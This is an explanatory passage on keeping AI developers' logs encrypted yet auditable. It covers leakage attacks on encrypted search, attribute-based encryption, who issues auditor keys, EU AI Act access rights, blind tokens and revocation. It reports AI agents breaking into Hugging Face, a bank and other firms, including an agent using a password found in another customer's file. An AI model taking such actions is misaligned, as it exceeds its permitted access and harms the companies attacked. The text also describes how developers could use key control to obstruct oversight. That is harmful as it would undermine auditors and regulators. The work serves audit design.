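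The groups are unlabeled at first. If the host knows the subjects of 1% of the records, it can use them to label the rest. Across four datasets, SAGE assigned the right subject to between 27.8% and 84.3% of records this way. The host can also use public statistics about how common each subject is. On a collection of news articles, this gave the right subject for 66.9% of the records and 68.1% of the searches. The attack also worked on Quiver, an existing system for encrypted vector search.

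A host that ran an auditor's similarity searches over agent transcripts could therefore learn which ones concern biology or hacking without reading them. It would learn nothing this way about transcripts that no search has returned.

### How much does the host already know?

Most attacks on keyword search only work if the attacker has some of the stored documents. Blackstone and colleagues question how an attacker could get 75% of them. One possibility they consider is that the owner encrypts data that is already public, but they call this contrived and a misuse of searchable encryption.

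A training corpus is close to this case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied about 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Developers have since become more secretive and also use licensed and machine-generated text, but anyone can still download Common Crawl.

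A host with the whole archive still wouldn't know which pages ended up in the corpus, though. OpenAI's filters reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, little more than 1%. Wrong guesses would undermine the attacks, because a host that assumes a discarded page is in the store will rule out the correct word when a search fails to return that page. The host would do better to start with pages that almost any filter would keep, such as Wikipedia articles.

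The text of public web pages needs no protection, but the choice of pages is a trade secret, and the auditor's questions may be too. If the host recognises most of the pages a search returns as one newspaper's articles, it can guess who is asking and why.

Private logs are much safer from these attacks because the host normally has no copies of them. Evaluation logs are partly an exception, since many tests use published questions. Private records can also become public later, as Enron's emails did when the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released them during its investigation. If a court or regulator publishes part of an AI developer's records, a host that has kept a history of searches can then run these attacks on it.

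Usage logs are also vulnerable because anyone with an account can add to them. Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou showed how an attacker can identify search terms by planting documents in a store. Suppose the host wants to know which of 1,024 words an investigator is searching for. It gives each word a ten-digit binary number and sends the chatbot ten prompts. The first contains every word whose first digit is 1, the second every word whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the developer's software indexes all the words in a prompt, and the host can recognise its own ten records by when they arrived, it can work out the word's number from which of them match the search.

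Blackstone and colleagues did the same by planting 4 to 16 kilobytes of text and observing only the total size of the results. Indexing only fields that users can't control, such as the date or the model's name, prevents this attack.

The host needs only a token, and no documents, to run the guessing attack on public-key search. If an auditor gave the host a token from the second version of the 2004 audit log, the host could test each guess with one pairing. At a millisecond per pairing, it could check a million company names in about 17 minutes. The original design avoids this because investigators do the searching themselves.

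### Visible labels and policies

Access control also leaks information, even when nobody runs a search. The 2006 key-policy scheme leaves labels unencrypted, so the host can count them to learn how many incidents a developer had in July and how many involved a browser. If a label contains the name of a new model, the host learns that name on the day the developer starts testing. This is a particular problem if the host also builds AI models.

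Basic ciphertext-policy ABE leaves each record's access policy unencrypted, so the host can read it. A transcript that only "biosecurity team OR government biosecurity auditor" can open probably concerns dangerous biology, and the host can use this to identify files worth stealing.

The developer could replace each label with a random code, but every July record would still have the same code, so the host could try to identify the codes by counting how often each one appears. Hidden vector encryption conceals the labels properly, but it is slow on large logs.

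### When several people search one store

An index can also reveal records to readers who have no right to see them. De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues give an example in *Selective and Private Access to Outsourced Data Centers*. A user is allowed to read Ann's row in a table of patients but not Gary's. Both patients live in postcode 22010, so the index contains the same code for both. The user sees Ann's postcode, finds the same index code beside Gary's row and learns that he lives in that postcode too.

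The user cannot decrypt Gary's row, which is encrypted with a different key, and the index alone shows only that two values are equal. But the user can decrypt the other row, so the match reveals Gary's postcode. In an AI developer's store, an auditor cleared to read one incident at a certain company could count all the other incidents there. ABE in principle allows a host to send ciphertexts to everyone who asks, but this is not quite safe if the host sends the index with them.

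De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues describe a remedy in which the code also depends on the user. Gary's row has codes only for people who may read it, and they differ from the codes in Ann's row. But someone who may read both rows has to ask for both codes whenever they search for the postcode. After seeing the two codes together a few times, the host can conclude that they stand for the same value. The remedy also requires the owner to share a secret with each user. The developer therefore has to know who the auditors are when it builds the index, which gives up ABE's main advantage for audits.

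A user might also collude with the host. If several users share a single index, one of them can tell the host which words occur in the records they can read. When another user's search returns those records, the host can more easily work out what that user searched for. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) lists such leakage between clients among the known weaknesses of shared indexes. Van Rompay, Molva and Önen (2017), in *A Leakage-Abuse Attack Against Multi-User Searchable Encryption*, warn that searchable encryption usually reveals more than the access pattern, and that the extra leakage can do much more harm.

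Giving each record its own search key doesn't necessarily stop the host from learning about the records and searches. Mylar, a framework for web applications, used such a scheme with a formal security model. Grubbs, McPherson and colleagues (2016) showed in *Breaking Web Applications Built On Top of Encrypted Data* that satisfying the model does not guarantee security, even against a host that only watches.

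### What it costs to hide searches

The simplest defence is padding, which adds false matches so that different searches look alike. Islam and colleagues propose grouping keywords and returning the same records for every keyword in a group. With groups of three, a host that knows the entire index has at most a one-in-three chance of identifying the searched keyword from the results.

In the example with 1,000 incident reports, "phishing", "malware" and "pathogen" could form such a group. A search for any of the three would then return every report that contains at least one of them, so an auditor searching for "pathogen" would download up to 80 reports to find six. The extra download is small for a few thousand short reports, but it is far larger when a rare word is grouped with a common one. Padding also works less well with ABE, because readers have to decrypt the results to discard the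 false matches. If an auditor's key doesn't open a report, they can't tell whether it is a false match or a real one.

Oblivious RAM hides which records a reader fetches from the host by moving and re-encrypting records at every access. Path ORAM, a well-known design, stores the records in a binary tree with about four slots at each branching point. To fetch one record, the reader's software downloads every slot on one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, then writes the path back rearranged. A million records need a tree about 20 levels deep, so each fetch moves about 80 slots in each direction. With ten billion training documents, each fetch moves about 136 slots each way, and retrieving the results of a search that matches 2,000 documents would move roughly 270,000.

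This is practical for occasional searches of short records. However, each reader needs the keys for the outer layer of encryption that the software renews, and Path ORAM's map of where everything is stored must stay up to date for all of them. Path ORAM also doesn't hide how many records a search returns, so the volume attack by Kellaris and colleagues still works. So do some of Blackstone and colleagues' attacks, although those that don't plant documents need about 80% of the collection.

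De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues describe a compromise with less overhead, called the shuffle index. For each real search, the software runs several fake ones and then shuffles the downloaded blocks. With nine fake searches and a tree in which each block leads to 100 others, finding one record in a million takes about 30 block downloads, and the host has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the real target. But the shuffle index can't be combined with their per-user codes, so a developer would have to choose between hiding searches from the host and hiding index values from other readers.

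A developer can also use a search scheme that hides the identities and individual sizes of the matching records. Blackstone and colleagues tested one such scheme, PBS, against all known attacks that require the attacker to have some of the documents. When the user made at least four searches, the best possible attack identified 0.02% of those searches.

### Records that must stay secret for years

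Incident records and user conversations may need protection for decades, long enough for somebody to find a mistake in the scheme. Marloes Venema and Greg Alpár broke eleven published ABE schemes in *A Bunch of Broken Schemes* (2021). They wrote out the exponents in each scheme's keys and ciphertexts and looked for a combination that gives the mask to someone without the right attributes. Nine of the eleven divide the attribute authority's role among several parties, which suits audits because no single party can then open everything. A developer that wants to divide the role this way should choose a scheme that has survived this kind of analysis.

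Quantum computers threaten every ABE scheme that relies on pairings, even those without mistakes. A large one could run Shor's algorithm, which efficiently recovers *a* from g^a. An attacker could therefore compute the 2006 scheme's master key from its public numbers alone and decrypt every record in the system. In the public-key version of the 2004 audit log, the attacker could recover the escrow agent's secret and make a token for any keyword.

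Symmetric encryption resists quantum attacks much better. The best general quantum attack roughly halves the effective length of a key, so a 256-bit key would still be infeasible to crack. An inverted index built with secret keys should stay secure for the same reason. But the records would not, even with a 256-bit key, because hybrid encryption stores that key beside the record, encrypted under ABE.

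Lattice-based ABE is meant to resist quantum attacks. Its security relies on the difficulty of solving a large system of linear equations when each one contains a small random error. Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee published a key-policy scheme of this kind in 2013 that supports any policy a logical circuit can express. Lattice schemes generally have much larger keys and ciphertexts than pairing schemes and are used less in practice. NIST's 2024 lattice-based encryption standard covers sending a key to one known recipient, not ABE.

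In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had found new cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. Until they release the details, outsiders can't tell exactly which ABE schemes, if any, are affected.

The second layer of encryption that Goyal and colleagues suggested for hiding labels would also reduce a developer's dependence on any one scheme. If it covered the ABE ciphertexts too and used a 256-bit symmetric key that the host never receives, the host could not open old records even if pairing-based or lattice-based cryptography were later broken. Someone other than the host would have to keep the key for decades and give it to each new auditor. If the keyholder or an auditor leaked it, the records would be only as secure as the ABE underneath.

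## Who decides that someone counts as an auditor?

In the usual examples of attribute-based encryption (ABE), the person who encrypts a record wants certain people to read it. *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption* (Lewko and Waters, 2011) describes an administrator who encrypts a junior academic's performance review for "(Computer Science AND Tenured) OR Dean's Office". The administrator has no reason to lock out the dean, so ABE only has to stop people who don't satisfy the policy.

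The formal definitions make the same assumption. The security game tests whether people without the right attributes can read a record. A separate condition, correctness, guarantees that people with the right attributes can read it if setup, encryption and key generation followed the scheme. Neither covers a data owner who deliberately writes a policy that no real auditor can satisfy.

An AI developer under audit owns the data being examined, and it may also write the access policies, label the records and run the attribute authority that issues the keys. If it encrypts its incident records for "accredited auditor AND approved by legal department", its lawyers can veto any investigation that needs those records, even though the encryption works as designed. An auditor could notice the second condition, since basic ciphertext-policy ABE leaves policies unencrypted, but a false label on a record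 is harder to notice.

Developers already have this kind of control without encryption. They usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, according to Brundage and colleagues. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Encrypting the logs would have changed who set those terms only if someone other than OpenAI had issued the keys.

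### Five possible key issuers

Whoever holds ABE's master secret can refuse to make a key, make a key that opens every record, or give an "auditor" key to someone who isn't an auditor. How much each of these matters depends on who holds the secret.

| Key issuer | Could it refuse a key? | Could it read everything? | Who might get a false "auditor" key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, but it normally has the originals anyway | A friendly firm that will write a favourable report |
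| Host | Yes | Yes, immediately, because it stores the ciphertexts | Its own staff, perhaps to help a rival AI product |
| Independent escrow agent | Yes | Yes, if it can get the ciphertexts | Anyone who bribes, deceives or hacks the agent |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes, if it can get the ciphertexts | Another part of the government, such as the police |
| Several parties jointly | Only if enough of them refuse | Only if enough of them cooperate | Anyone whom enough of them approve |

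If the developer issues the keys, the main danger is that it will refuse to give them to auditors. If the developer must hold the master secret, its internal auditors, who report to the board, would be better custodians than the team whose work is under review. They would still be employees, though, and Gomez and colleagues note that in-house auditing raises more concerns about independence than outsourcing does.

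The host is the worst choice, because the encryption exists mainly to stop it from reading the records.

An independent escrow agent has less reason to obstruct an audit, but its independence depends on who pays it and who can replace it. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors that would suit an escrow agent equally well, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

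A regulator would not refuse its own investigators, but it might refuse a private auditor, a court's expert or a foreign agency. It could also open any user conversation in the store at any time. Users and developers would have good reason to object, especially when several governments want the same power.

### Splitting the master secret

Several organisations can share the master secret so that none of them ever holds all of it. In the public-key version of the 2004 audit log, the search token for a keyword is Q^u, where anyone can compute Q from the keyword and *u* is the escrow agent's secret. Suppose that *u* is 7 and, as in the earlier example with arithmetic modulo 11, two agents hold the shares 10 and 2. The first agent gives the investigator Q^10 and the second gives Q^2. The investigator squares the first and divides by the second, which gives

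Q^(2·10 − 2) = Q^18 = Q^7.

The investigator now has the token, and nobody has had to reassemble *u*.

With more agents, the designers can choose how many must take part in issuing a key. If any *t* of *n* agents can issue one, misuse takes *t* dishonest agents and blocking a key takes *n* − *t* + 1. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given *n*, raising *t* makes misuse harder but obstruction easier. With five agents and a threshold of three, misuse and obstruction each take three agents. If all five must agree, any one of them has a veto, so a developer among them could block every audit.

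Splitting the secret has other drawbacks. More people learn what each investigator is looking for, since every agent taking part sees the keyword. The agents also have to last as long as the records. If three of the five organisations close and lose their shares, nobody can issue another key. Hohenberger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* that the records lose their protection once an attacker compromises enough of the agents.

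### Different authorities for different attributes

Lewko and Waters instead let different authorities certify different attributes. In their system, anyone can become an authority by publishing a public key, and the authorities don't need to know about each other. An accreditation body could certify "accredited auditor" while a regulator certifies "assigned to case 12". If a record required both, the accreditation body couldn't open it with its own attribute alone.

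Ordinary ABE prevents people from pooling their keys by putting the same random number in every part of one person's key. Independent authorities can't do this, because no single party makes the whole key. Lewko and Waters use the reader's identity instead. Each reader has a unique identifier, and a public function H turns it into an element of the group. When the reader applies their key for attribute *x* to a record, the result is

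e(g, g)^λ · e(g, H(identifier))^w.

Here λ is the attribute's share of the secret that unlocks the record, and *w* is its share of zero. If all the parts belong to the same person, combining them recovers the secret and makes the zero shares cancel.

Suppose, working modulo 11, that the secret is 7, with shares 10 and 2, and that the shares of zero are 4 and 8. If the reader's identifier gives the exponent 5, the first attribute produces 10 + 4·5 = 30, which reduces to 8. The second produces 2 + 8·5 = 42, which reduces to 9. Twice the first minus the second is 7, the secret, so the reader can open the record.

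A dishonest authority can give its own attributes to anyone, but it can't issue another authority's. Either authority can block access if the policy joins the two attributes with AND, and either can open the record alone if the policy uses OR. The security proof assumes that the attacker chooses at the start which authorities to corrupt, but a real attacker might bribe one years later.

The bigger problem for audits is that the developer, as the data owner, still chooses which authorities to name in the policy. It could name a lenient accreditation body, or one that it set up itself. Using several authorities protects an auditor only if a law or contract specifies which ones the developer must accept. If an agency is created after the records are encrypted, the existing policy can't include its public key, so the developer would have to encrypt the records again to add it.

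### Keys without a master secret

Registered ABE removes the master secret. Each user makes their own private key and sends the matching public key, along with their attributes, to a "key curator". The curator combines everyone's public keys into one short master public key, which data owners use for encryption. The curator holds no secrets, so someone who breaks into its computers finds nothing that can decrypt a record. Its calculations are also deterministic, so outsiders can repeat them to check the result.

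The curator still decides who counts as an auditor, because it checks people's attributes before registering them. Hohenberger and colleagues compare this to the checks certificate authorities make before vouching for a website. A developer acting as curator could turn an auditor away or register a false one. But the false auditor's key would appear among the public keys, and it could open only records encrypted after that registration.

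The same time limit applies to real auditors. For the key-policy form, *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) requires that a registered user can decrypt matching records encrypted under the master public key in force at registration "or any subsequent" one. This guarantee doesn't extend to older records, so an investigator who registers in 2027 can't open an agent's transcript that the developer encrypted in July 2026.

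This gives up the main advantage of using ABE in audits, that the developer can encrypt records before anyone knows who will investigate them. A regulator could register its own key in advance and open old records for investigators it appoints later. But that key would have to open every record the regulator might ever need, which brings back most of the dangers of a master secret.

Other limits are more manageable. The scheme by Hohenberger and colleagues fixes the maximum number of users at the start. To let people join one at a time, it keeps registers of doubling size, with 1, 2, 4, 8 places and so on, and each record carries a ciphertext for every register in use. Each user also has a "helper key", which makes their private key work with the latest master public key. With a maximum of 1,024 users, the scheme has 11 registers and each user's helper key needs at most 11 updates.

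The scheme also needs a long string of public numbers, which a trusted party must generate once. The string's length grows with the square of the maximum number of users, so raising the maximum from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it about 100 times longer. *Pairing-Based Registered ABE for Boolean Formulas with a Linear-Size CRS* (Stracovsky, Waters and Wu) presents a version in which the same change makes the string only 10 times longer. Since a developer is unlikely to have more than a few thousand auditors, either version might be practical. *Multi-Authority Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (Lu, Waters and Wu, 2025) covers the case where different organisations manage the attributes.

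### Attributes and legal powers

An attribute is a label that a person either has or lacks. A legal right to see records, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, also depends on the product, the purpose of the inquiry and what the investigator has already tried.

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the main investigator for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 91*, as published by the Commission, allows it to request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

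If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Neither article nor the new rules' list of access types mentions training data, so the Commission would have to rely on more general wording to request it.

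National market surveillance authorities have an explicit right to training data only for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as their tasks require it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies with the AI Act and tests based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient.

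| Who is asking | What they may see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, requesting information | Documentation and other necessary information about a general-purpose model | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| European Commission or its experts, evaluating a model | The model, possibly with weights, source code and employee-level access | Earlier information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
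| National market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets of a high-risk system | Access is relevant and necessary for its tasks |
| The same authority, requesting source code | Source code of a high-risk system | Code is necessary and other tests were insufficient |

Even "market surveillance authority" would be a poor attribute for an access policy. The competent authority is normally the financial supervisor for a bank's credit-scoring system, typically the data protection authority for police uses, and the European Data Protection Supervisor for an EU institution. Member states can sometimes choose a different body. If a bank and a police force use the same model, which authority should read a record about it depends on who was using the model.

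Someone also has to judge an auditor's independence before an authority can record it as an attribute, and revisit that judgment when circumstances change. When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers shared ownership, management and staff, previous appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months. The provider can object to the choice, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

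The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, offers a better model for issuing keys. Under Article 40, researchers apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers". They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The regulator grants this status for one research project and asks the platform for the data. The platform can request changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. An ABE authority could follow the same procedure and issue a key-policy key that decrypts only the records the project needs. The AI Act's powers to request information and evaluate models do not give researchers acting on their own a comparable right.

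According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, New York City and California have recent laws on audits or related assessments of AI, and some US federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". It defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the requirement. A duty to report is also much weaker than a right to inspect, because the developer writes the report.

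US courts can go further, as in the New York Times case, where orders covered tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations. When users typed those conversations, nobody could have written a policy naming the newspaper's experts as readers. Key-policy ABE would suit such an order better than ciphertext-policy ABE, because the authority could write the experts' access policy into a new key.

A court can order the developer to produce its originals or the key issuer to make a key, but the order itself can't decrypt anything. If the developer has deleted its readable copies and the issuer has closed or is beyond the court's reach, the records may stay unreadable despite a valid order. A court could also order the issuer to open far more than the case requires, since the master secret can unlock every record.

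Sometimes the legal right itself is in dispute. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. If the logs were encrypted, the issuer would have to make or refuse a key before that question was settled. In practice, the issuer would be deciding a point of law, at least until a court did.

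### What a search request reveals

In the 2004 audit log, an investigator has to tell the escrow agent which keyword to search for. If an auditor asks for tokens for "tool: browser", "company: Northfield Bank" and "monitor: disabled", the agent can guess that the auditor suspects an unmonitored AI system of breaking into the bank. If the developer is the agent, or hears about the requests, it can prepare its staff for questions or change records it has not yet uploaded. A request for an ABE key reveals just as much if the key's policy names the same terms.

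An investigation under the AI Act can't be entirely secret, because the Commission must state the purpose of its requests for information or access. But the stated purpose can be much more general than a list of search terms. For evaluations, the new rules let the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model. A developer that issued every search token for an encrypted store of its records would get the same kind of information about searches as that logging would give about model access.

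Blind key issue lets an auditor obtain a token without revealing the keyword. The basic idea is easiest to see with the token Q^u from the 2004 log:

1. The auditor computes Q from the keyword, chooses a random number *b* and sends the issuer Q^b.
2. The issuer applies its secret and returns Q^(bu).
3. The auditor removes *b* by raising the result to the power 1/b, which gives Q^u.

Suppose the exponent hidden in Q is 4, *u* is 7 and *b* is 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11. The auditor sends an element with exponent 4·3 = 12, which reduces to 1. The issuer returns one with exponent 1·7 = 7. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, since 3·4 reduces to 1, so the auditor gets 7·4 = 28, which reduces to 6. This is the correct token, because 4·7 also reduces to 6. The issuer sees only the exponent 1, which could equally have come from a keyword with exponent 5 and *b* = 9.

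Camenisch, Kohlweiss and colleagues (2009), in *Blind and Anonymous Identity-Based Encryption and Authorised Private Searches*, found it much harder to design a blind protocol for the encryption used in the 2004 log, so they built theirs on a different scheme. To make the protocol secure, both sides contribute random numbers and prove that they followed it. Without these proofs, a dishonest issuer might make the protocol fail for a particular keyword and learn from the failure that the auditor had asked for it.

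But an issuer who can't see the keyword can't check whether it falls within the investigation. An auditor with permission to search for "tool: browser" could ask for a named user's conversations instead. Camenisch and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests and, for stronger control, involving a judge.

The investigator first tells the judge the keyword. If the judge approves, they sign a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. In the scheme they use, the commitment is

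C = g^x · h^r,

where *x* represents the keyword and *r* is a random number that hides it. The investigator can't later claim that C contains a different keyword. The investigator then shows the signed commitment to the issuer and proves, without opening it, that the blinded request contains the same keyword. The issuer learns that a judge approved the search but not what the search is for. A warrant can also include a start and end date, so that the token finds only records from that period.

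The judge still learns what the investigator suspects. Involving a judge helps if the judge has less reason than the issuer to warn the developer, but it adds another person who can refuse. In an audit without a court case, an independent legal officer could take the judge's place.

The design also handles only single keywords. Camenisch and colleagues leave searches that combine keywords with AND or OR for future work, and they leave open how to keep the protocol secure when many requests run at once. To hide the results from the database, they use private information retrieval, which lets a reader fetch an item without revealing which one. The database can still estimate how many records matched from the number of fetches, unless the reader adds dummy fetches.

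### When two investigators work together

Collusion resistance also stops two officials from combining their keys even when the law allows them to work together. Article 74 allows market surveillance authorities to investigate jointly, with or without the Commission, when certain high-risk systems present a serious risk in two or more member states.

Suppose an incident transcript contains users' private messages, and its policy is "safety investigator AND privacy investigator". A safety agency certifies the first attribute and a data protection agency certifies the second. Each agency sends one person. With the shares from the earlier example and identifiers that give the exponents 5 and 6, the two investigators can't open the transcript, even together.

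| | Safety part | Privacy part | Twice the first minus the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | 8 | No key | Cannot calculate |
| Privacy investigator | No key | 6 | Cannot calculate |
| Both, combining their parts | 8 | 6 | 10, so the record stays closed |
| Joint identifier | 0 | 4 | 7, so the record opens |

In the last row, the agencies fix this by creating a new identifier for the joint team, which here gives the exponent 3. Each agency then issues its own attribute to that identifier, so the two parts work together. The investigators don't need a joint key for records that one of them can already open, since that person can decrypt the record and, if the law allows it, show it to the other.

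A joint key is a reasonable answer, partly because its issuer must approve the cooperation and can keep a record of it. But getting one takes time and lets the issuer know that two agencies are working together. If the developer issues the keys, the developer can block the cooperation. A joint key also makes leaks harder to trace to one person.

In this example, the joint key decrypts every transcript with the same policy, including those from unrelated cases. With key-policy ABE, the authority could instead give the team a key for "incident AND private messages AND July 2026", which would decrypt only the records under joint investigation.

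## What happens when an investigation changes direction or access must end?

Most research on changing access rights focuses on employees, whose access changes when they are hired, promoted or leave. In *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016) simulated organisations with 35 to 493 users, whose administrators made between 0.6 and 2.2 access changes a day, or about one change per user every two to seven months. An investigator may need new access several times in one day, because each answer determines what they need to ask next.

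### One investigation in three steps

Suppose Northfield Bank reports a break-in by an AI agent, and the agent's developer stores its encrypted agent logs with an outside host. Each log entry has labels for the model, the date and the tools the agent used, as well as searchable keywords, including the names of companies the agent contacted.

| Step | What the investigator wants | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
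| 1. A keyword | Entries that mention Northfield Bank | A new search token |
| 2. A date range | Everything model P did from 30 June to 2 July | A new ABE key |
| 3. A missing label | Every case in which an agent used a password nobody had given it | New labels on the records, or a much broader key |

The first step of the investigation works as in the 2004 audit log, where a token for one keyword finds and decrypts the matching entries. Here, the matching entries show that model P logged in to the bank on 3 July with a valid password. To learn where the password came from, the investigator asks for everything the model did in the three days before the login. The log entries are already labelled, so under key-policy ABE the issuer only has to write the dates into a new key.

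Limiting a keyword search to certain dates is harder, because a token in the 2004 log works on every entry regardless of date. Davis, Monrose and Reiter (2004), in *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs*, solved this by dividing the log into periods. Each entry contains, for each of its keywords, an encrypted pointer to the previous entry with that keyword, so a search follows the pointers backwards through the log. A pointer into an earlier period has a second layer of encryption that only that period's key removes. Searching for three keywords over 30 days therefore takes 33 keys, instead of the 90 needed if each combination had its own key.

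An investigator can combine keys from different requests. If the log's owner approves "Northfield Bank" for July and later "password reset" for June, the investigator can also search June for "Northfield Bank". Davis and colleagues allow for this in their definition of privacy, which protects only entries outside the combined set of approved words and periods. If an investigation changed direction often, its scope would grow beyond what anyone had approved. The server also fixes the length of a period when it writes the log. If it closes a period once a week, no key can be limited to a single day.

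The third step is the difficult one. Suppose the agent found the password in a file that an unrelated customer had uploaded. The investigator now wants to know whether other agents have also found passwords in unrelated customers' files, but nobody thought to label such entries. A key to every entry in which an agent used a tool would open the relevant entries, along with perhaps a million others.

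### Adding a label afterwards

In the 2006 key-policy scheme, a record's component for label *i* is Tᵢ^s, where *s* is a random number chosen for that record. Tᵢ and Y are public, so anyone who knows *s* can add a label, but they can also compute the mask Y^s and open the record. Storing *s* is therefore as risky as storing the record's symmetric key. The host has neither, so the developer has to add labels, using either a stored key or its unencrypted originals.

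The long ciphertext can stay as it is, because only the short symmetric key has to be re-encrypted under the new labels. *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (Chiu, 2026) reports an average of 58.8 milliseconds for a similar update on a laptop. At that speed, updating a million log entries would take about 16 hours and updating ten billion training documents would take nearly 19 years, though many machines could share the work.

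Before that, somebody has to read the entries to decide which ones get the label. A language model could do most of the reading, but the developer would run it, define the label and learn what the investigator suspects. For a few thousand incident records, giving the investigator a broader key would be simpler.

Sometimes the keywords on the records are still right but the policy on who can search them needs to change, for example because a new agency has gained powers since the developer encrypted them. In *DABKS*, Hu, Liu and colleagues adapted attribute-based keyword search so that the host can change the policy on stored keywords. If a keyword's policy contains a share *q*, the host stores g^q. To change the share to *q′*, the developer sends g^(q′−q), and the host multiplies it by g^q to get g^q′ without learning *q* or *q′*. Adding an agency as an alternative in an OR is simpler, because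 the developer sends one new part and the existing parts stay the same.

The owner has to keep the random shares for every keyword to calculate the changes. If the new policy is stricter, the host also has to delete the old version. The method changes who can search, but it doesn't help an investigator whose keyword was never attached.

### Keys for staff and subcontractors

Audit firms divide work among staff and sometimes hire outside specialists. With delegation, a firm can derive keys for these people from its own key. Goyal and colleagues prove that the firm can do this for any policy stricter than its own, but not for a broader one.

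Suppose a firm's key opens July incidents, and the secret hidden in it is 7, again modulo 11. The firm wants a key that also requires "browser". The firm doesn't know the secret, but it can multiply hidden numbers by known ones and add known numbers to them.

1. The firm multiplies the hidden numbers in its key by 6, which turns the 7 into 42, or 9. This becomes the share for "July incident".
2. It makes a new part for "browser" with a share of 0. Twice the first share minus the second is 18, which is 7, so the secret is intact.
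3. It picks a random line through zero, such as 4X, and adds the line's values to the shares. They become 9 + 4 = 13, or 2, and 0 + 8 = 8. Twice 2 minus 8 is −4, which is again 7.

With the third step, the specialist needs both parts and can't work backwards to the firm's key, because they don't know the random line. Without that step, they could ignore the "browser" part, because subtracting zero changes nothing.

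The issuer doesn't learn how the firm has divided the work. A firm with keys for several assignments can combine them with an OR and derive narrower keys from the result. If the firm's own key has an expiry condition, every derived key has it too, since a derived key cannot open more than the key it came from.

But the issuer can't tell how many derived keys exist or who has them, because a specialist can derive more keys and pass them on. If a derived key leaks, the issuer may have to cancel the whole firm's access, so it would be sensible for the contract to require a list of derived keys.

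### Ending access to new and old records

A file server can delete an account. With ABE, the host may send ciphertexts to anyone, so removing someone means making their key useless.

One way is to let keys expire. In Chiu's system, which uses ciphertext-policy ABE, this works as follows:

1. The policy on every record requires the current period, such as "period 12", as well as the usual attributes.
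2. When period 13 begins, the attribute authority issues the new period's attribute to everyone who should keep access.
3. The data owner encrypts each record's symmetric key again under a policy that requires "period 13".

In a test with 30 building maintenance logs, a contractor could open all 30 before his removal but none of the updated versions afterwards, while two colleagues kept their access. Chiu also simulated 30 removals in three minutes from a system with 200 records. Updating every record after each removal took 1,292 seconds of computation, compared with 775 seconds when updates ran every ten seconds and 129 seconds when they ran every minute.

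Key expiry saves work only if people are removed more often than keys expire. An audit programme that removes one person a year but renews keys monthly would do 12 times as many updates as necessary. Expiry also lets the issuer quietly end an investigation by not renewing the investigator's key.

Another weakness is that Chiu's system keeps old versions of the encrypted symmetric keys on a ledger, so that people can check what was published. Carl's old key still opens those versions, which contain the same symmetric keys as the new ones, so he can still read the records if he can download them. Chiu promises only that a removed user can't open newly published keys.

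Issuing a separate update to each user is wasteful when there are many. Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters, in *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption*, use a tree to reduce the number of updates, a technique from earlier work on identity-based encryption. Suppose eight auditors are at the ends of a tree that branches in two at each level. Each auditor's key has a part for every point on the path from their place to the top. To remove auditor 3, the authority publishes updates for three points, which cover auditors 1 and 2, auditor 4, and auditors 5 to 8. Auditor 3's key has no part that fits any of these updates. With 1,024 auditors, removing one takes ten updates instead of 1,023.

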